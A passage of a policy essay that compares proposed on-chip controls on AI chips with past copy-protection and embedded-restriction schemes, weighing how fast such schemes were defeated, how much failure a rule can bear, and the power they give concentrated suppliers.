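| Banknote check in copiers | Printed circles | Amateur forgers | None recorded | New machines only | Copier makers | No | Unclear |
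| Banknote check in Photoshop | Digital watermark | Amateur forgers | 3 months | New versions | Central banks | Not at first | Unclear |
| Tracking dots | Nothing; marks each page | Counterfeiters | 10 to 20 years (code read) | None known | Printer makers | No | Probably in some cases |
| Gun-part check in 3D printers | Shape of the part | Home gun-makers | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | Printer makers | Yes | Not yet in use |
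| DVD (CSS) | Player's key | Copiers of films | 2½ years | No | Player makers | Yes | No, but sales grew |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD (AACS) | Player's key | Copiers of films | Under a year | New discs only | Player makers | Yes | Briefly |
| Video cables (HDCP) | Device's key | Makers of copying devices | About 10 years | New equipment only | Device makers | Yes | Partly |
| Six game consoles | Maker's signature | Hobbyists and pirates | Half a year to over 12 years | Firmware yes, boot ROM no | Console makers | Yes | Xbox One yes, others mixed |
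| PC games (Denuvo) | That the copy is genuine | Pirates | Same day to never | New games | Publishers | Yes | For early sales |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Pattern of memory use | Miners | 3 weeks in part, 14 months in full | New cards only | Nvidia and miners | Yes | Little visible effect |
| Clipper chip | Access package for police | Criminals | About a year | None known | Government and buyers | Yes | No |
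| Pentium III serial number | Nothing; reports identity | Fraudsters | None; Intel dropped it | Could be switched off | Intel | Yes | No |

How long a restriction held was only loosely related to how its backers fared. The check in Photoshop held for three months, yet Adobe has kept it for more than twenty years. DVD sales grew after CSS failed, and Clipper failed mostly because hardly anyone wanted to buy it. These times are therefore a poor basis for predicting how an on-chip control would fare, unless AI chips resemble the older products in the ways that mattered.

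### The precedents that writers choose

Rohlf compares on-chip controls to digital rights management (DRM) because their design and enforcement are so similar, and worries that such systems get broken.

Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, draws the same comparison but worries more about how working controls would affect owners. DRM tied customers to particular sellers and made some works impossible to preserve. Vipra expects chip licences to give chip companies or the US government similar power over what owners may do with their hardware.

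Nvidia compared on-chip controls to the Clipper chip. Reber, the company's chief security officer, rejected a more favorable comparison, to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because those features are optional and the phone's owner controls them. CPO Magazine read the Clipper passage as a message to Washington rather than to the Chinese regulator that had summoned the company.

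Supporters point to products that work. Besides its examples of attestation, CNAS (2024) cites the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised apps, and says defence products widely use similar mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Critics of on-chip controls have mostly chosen failures as precedents, and supporters have mostly chosen successes, which is a reason to be wary of both. A RAND report warns that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular ways of governing it. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match.

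### Number and place of the devices

Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switches, and any owner can take one apart at home without anyone noticing. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If they were all in clusters of only 10,000, they would fill about 2,000 sites. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in 2020 that chips are made from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

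Business software is a closer precedent than consoles. Anderson explains in *Copyright and DRM* that software companies largely gave up on technical protection for mass-market programs because hobbyists removed it for fun and it interfered with paying customers' backups. Suing home users over a few dollars wasn't worth the trouble. From 1988, Microsoft and others pursued large companies that tolerated unlicensed copies, and Microsoft came to earn most of its revenue from customers with more than 25,000 licences each. A cloud company with 25,000 AI chips is in a similar position. It is easy to find and has assets and a reputation to lose, so a control that only makes cheating visible may be enough.

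That argument covers only chips whose owners admit to having them and let inspectors in. Chips are also harder to find than the nuclear material the IAEA tracks, which, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, gives off radiation that border guards can detect. A training run doesn't have to stay in one place, either. INTELLECT-1 was trained on scattered computers that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. The small number of sites is therefore an advantage for agreements between cooperative parties, but it helps much less against smuggling, the problem American officials most want to solve.

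### Hobbyists, pirates and states

Few of the older cases involved a well-funded opponent. The best example is pay television, which Anderson describes. Satellite broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip that held the keys for decrypting programmes. In the 1990s commercial pirates paid laboratories to copy the cards, and by mid-1995 piracy was costing Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, 5 per cent of its revenue. Pirates copied each new card within months. Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, when a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to replace them more than once a year.

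The broadcasters eventually recovered. They bought and studied pirate cards, then broadcast changes that stopped those cards from working. They also moved to cards with special encryption circuits. Only a handful of laboratories could still attack these, and the broadcasters then hired many of those laboratories as consultants. Sky pursued the leading pirates through the courts, and in one case private detectives tracked a fugitive to New Zealand.

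Sky's experience is encouraging for controls that need regular renewal, because it shows that a protection can recover after years of defeats. But Sky could buy the pirates' cards only because the pirates were selling them to the public. A state that had defeated an AI chip's protection would have no such product to sell, and its laboratories would not be for hire.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could not attack large numbers of chips one by one, because the work would be "economically implausible". A chip worth $30,000 justifies a good deal of work, so cost alone may not prevent such attacks, but the time required could. Nobody has published how long it would take to attack an AI chip with an on-chip control. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a specialised laboratory needed a day for each chip, 10,000 chips would take one laboratory 27 years,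 or a hundred laboratories 100 days.

In the same paper, Ansari doubts that the smallest proposed circuits leave enough room for their own defence. Each off-switch block is limited to about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari thinks this may be too few because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to use extra space and power to resist laboratory attacks.

The older cases are better evidence of which designs will fail than of which will succeed. A state can defeat any design that a hobbyist can. The Xbox One held out for twelve years against people who wanted free games, but that is almost no evidence of how long a chip would hold out against an opponent prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

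### What one defeat releases

Probably the most important difference in favour of on-chip controls is that one person who unlocks a film can give everyone a perfect copy, while unlocking an AI chip yields only that chip's computation. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips. Even a class break, which works on every chip of the same design, helps only people who already have the chips, and those remain scarce and expensive.

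A training run produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that anyone who obtains the weights can copy and distribute them without physical limits, although files of several terabytes may be harder to steal unnoticed. Developers can also use a large model to train smaller ones. The result of a single unauthorised run could therefore spread like a copied film and become available to everyone, including people who never owned a restricted chip.

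*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI chips might be easier to secure than ordinary computers because they are more specialised. One possibility was a chip that would not let anyone copy a trained model off it unless the original was deleted first. This would be copy protection in the full sense, and like earlier copy protection it would fail once a single copy escaped. It would also not stop a developer who was authorised to have the model from publishing it.

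How far a chip resembles a disc therefore depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants to limit a rival country's total computing power, each chip that escapes the controls sets it back only slightly, but if it wants to keep a dangerous model from existing, a single successful training run can defeat that goal entirely.

### How much failure a rule can bear

Shops still take cash despite a small number of counterfeits. Film studios could also tolerate some failures of copy protection. Armstrong (2006), in *Digital Rights Management and the Process of Fair Use*, describes DRM as a "speedbump" that slows mass copying, which is enough if most people would rather pay than wait.

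Some supporters of on-chip controls ask for far more. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure others that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". Rohlf likewise thinks a control must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

Suppose a control works on 99.9 per cent of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips. It would fail on 20,000, and half that number could perform 10^26 operations in most of a year. These 20,000 chips would hardly matter if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but a single owner with all of them would have enough for a large secret training run. Forged banknotes have no such threshold, because a thousand of them do about a thousand times the harm of one.

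The chance of evasion also depends on how many groups try. If *n* groups each try to hide a training run, and each independently succeeds with probability *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent chance each, that is 64 per cent. A control that stops 19 attempts in 20 would therefore be inadequate for a treaty, even though a film studio would consider it excellent.

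Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends governing in layers. If two layers each missed 5 per cent of attempts independently, together they would miss 0.25 per cent, and the same 20 groups would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success. But layers are seldom independent. A location check and a licence that rely on the same device key would fail together.

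Export control can tolerate many more failures. A location check that cut smuggling into China from 450,000 chips to 225,000 would still be useful. The older cases are a reasonable guide for that aim, but a poor one for a ban on a certain kind of training, which is expected to work almost perfectly. That expectation depends partly on how dangerous the resulting model is judged to be. Rohlf, writing in 2024, doubted that larger models are more dangerous and said that people mostly assumed it without supporting data. Anyone who shares that doubt can accept a less reliable control on training.

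### A handful of suppliers

Central banks could reach every maker of colour copiers through one trade association. AI chips have similarly few makers, with fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. Reaching every maker is much harder for desktop 3D printers, because production is less concentrated and people can build the printers from parts.

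Dominating a market does not guarantee that customers will accept a control, though. Intel dominated the market for PC processors and still dropped its processor serial number. Nvidia's customers probably have less room to refuse, because Intel's customers could keep their old PCs or buy a new one and switch the number off, while companies competing in AI are trying to buy every fast chip they can get.

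The same concentration puts a lot of power in few hands. Vipra argues that arbitrary limits on who may train models would be especially harmful in an AI market that already has few competitors. Other countries would also have no way to verify that the US government was not letting someone make chips without the control. In Vipra's view, a control could fail at its original purpose and still make it easier for governments to watch people and for companies to restrict them. That fear is reasonable, because police found new uses for tracking dots whether or not the dots stopped many counterfeiters.

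The concentration of chip supply may not last either. China has strong strategic reasons to build its own AI chips, whereas no government had such a reason to build a rival copier industry to escape the banknote check. Vipra expects on-chip controls to push China further toward making its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theory model with a similar result, in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own development and very loose ones encourage evasion. The paper concludes that governments could impose controls through today's suppliers for only a limited period, and that the most ambitious controls may take about that long to develop.

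### Who gains from protection

In January 2005 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, asked a conference in Berlin who would benefit from stronger DRM. Anderson recounts his argument that when a technology ties two industries together, economic theory predicts the more concentrated one will usually gain more. Music had four large companies and many small ones, while the platforms that played it belonged mainly to Apple, Microsoft and Sony. The record companies scoffed. But the protection they had demanded strengthened Apple, which supplied it, and by the end of the year they were asking the British government and the European Commission to do something about Apple, for instance by forcing it to open its protection system to others.

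Anderson's account of web browsers follows the same pattern. Since 2017 a browser has needed protection software from Google to show services such as Netflix. Mozilla held out longest of the major browser makers, then gave in because it expected most of its users to leave otherwise. In 2020 Google stopped supplying the software to open-source browsers. Protection that film companies had wanted in order to stop copying thus gave Google a say in who could make a competitive browser.

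With AI chips, governments are in the record companies' position. They want the restriction, but Nvidia would build much of it, and the market for AI chips is far more concentrated than the cloud market it supplies. Varian's reasoning suggests that Nvidia would gain power over its cloud customers. Nvidia reportedly already asks them for lists of their own customers before allocating chips. These lists help to find smugglers, but they would also help a company decide whom to favour or how much to charge.

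A maker could also use expiring licences to put pressure on its customers. In 1993 an English court convicted the director of a software company whose customers had to enter regular unlock codes. He had used the codes to force payment of a disputed invoice, and the customer lost access to its own data. A regulator would be wise to forbid such behaviour in advance, because O'Gara and colleagues list enforcing a company's own terms of service among the possible uses of on-chip controls.

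Anderson used to think that competition would limit the harm from locks on printer cartridges and other accessories. By 2020 he had changed his mind, partly because early in the Covid pandemic hospitals ran short of batteries for respirators made by the American company 3M. They could no longer get the factory's output. The batteries cost about $5 to make and sold for over $200, but other suppliers could not fill the gap because the batteries contained authentication chips and 3M would not release the keys. Whoever held the keys to AI chips could become a similar bottleneck in an emergency.

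The parallel with music has limits. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives them bargaining power with Nvidia that a small record label did not have with Apple. A government can also require an independent body to run the checks. A chip maker loses money if a control drives customers away, so it has a reason to build a weak one. These incentives suggest that makers will welcome controls that tie customers more closely to their products and resist those that reduce sales. So far, Nvidia has expanded its own monitoring and campaigned against kill switches, which fits this pattern but would also fit a sincere belief that kill switches are dangerous.

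### How good the evidence is

The table covers embedded restrictions that became known, usually because a hacker published something, a company sued or customers complained. People have little reason to write about a restriction that works without trouble, so these cases are not a random sample.

Anderson gives an example from 1981, when he worked for a company whose stock-control software stopped every few months and displayed a message telling the customer to ring technical support. If the caller was from the licensed business, the company gave out a password for the next few months. Anyone who understood the lock could have defeated it easily, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who rang the number. The lock "worked fine", and it is on record only because Anderson later wrote a textbook.

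There may be many such cases, and the record of defeats probably makes embedded restrictions look weaker than they are on average. But failures can stay hidden too, and some of the successes that CNAS cites could be less secure than they appear. Overestimating security is the more dangerous error for AI chips, because the most likely serious opponents have good reason to keep a successful attack secret.

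The time until defeat also depends on how hard people tried. The copiers' banknote check has no dated defeat, which may mean that the check is strong, or that anyone who got past it counterfeited money instead of publishing the method. The dozen rows amount to fewer than a dozen independent tests, because the same studios backed CSS, AACS and HDCP, and Microsoft designed the Xbox One after seeing the protections on two earlier consoles fail.

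None of the cases has a clean control group, such as a set of buyers who were sold an unprotected version of the same console. Zhang's study of music and Volckmann's of PC games come closest, but both measured sales, a measure of little use to a government trying to restrict computing power. In principle, a government could run a trial with AI chips by requiring location checks on only some shipments and comparing how many went missing with and without the checks. But smugglers would then prefer the unchecked shipments, so the checks would look more effective than they would be if every chip had them.

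In 2024, CNAS proposed a more direct test, a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. If someone claimed the prize quickly, that would be stronger evidence about the chips' security than any comparison with DVD players. An unclaimed prize would be harder to interpret, because the people best able to win it might work for a government that wanted to keep the weakness secret.
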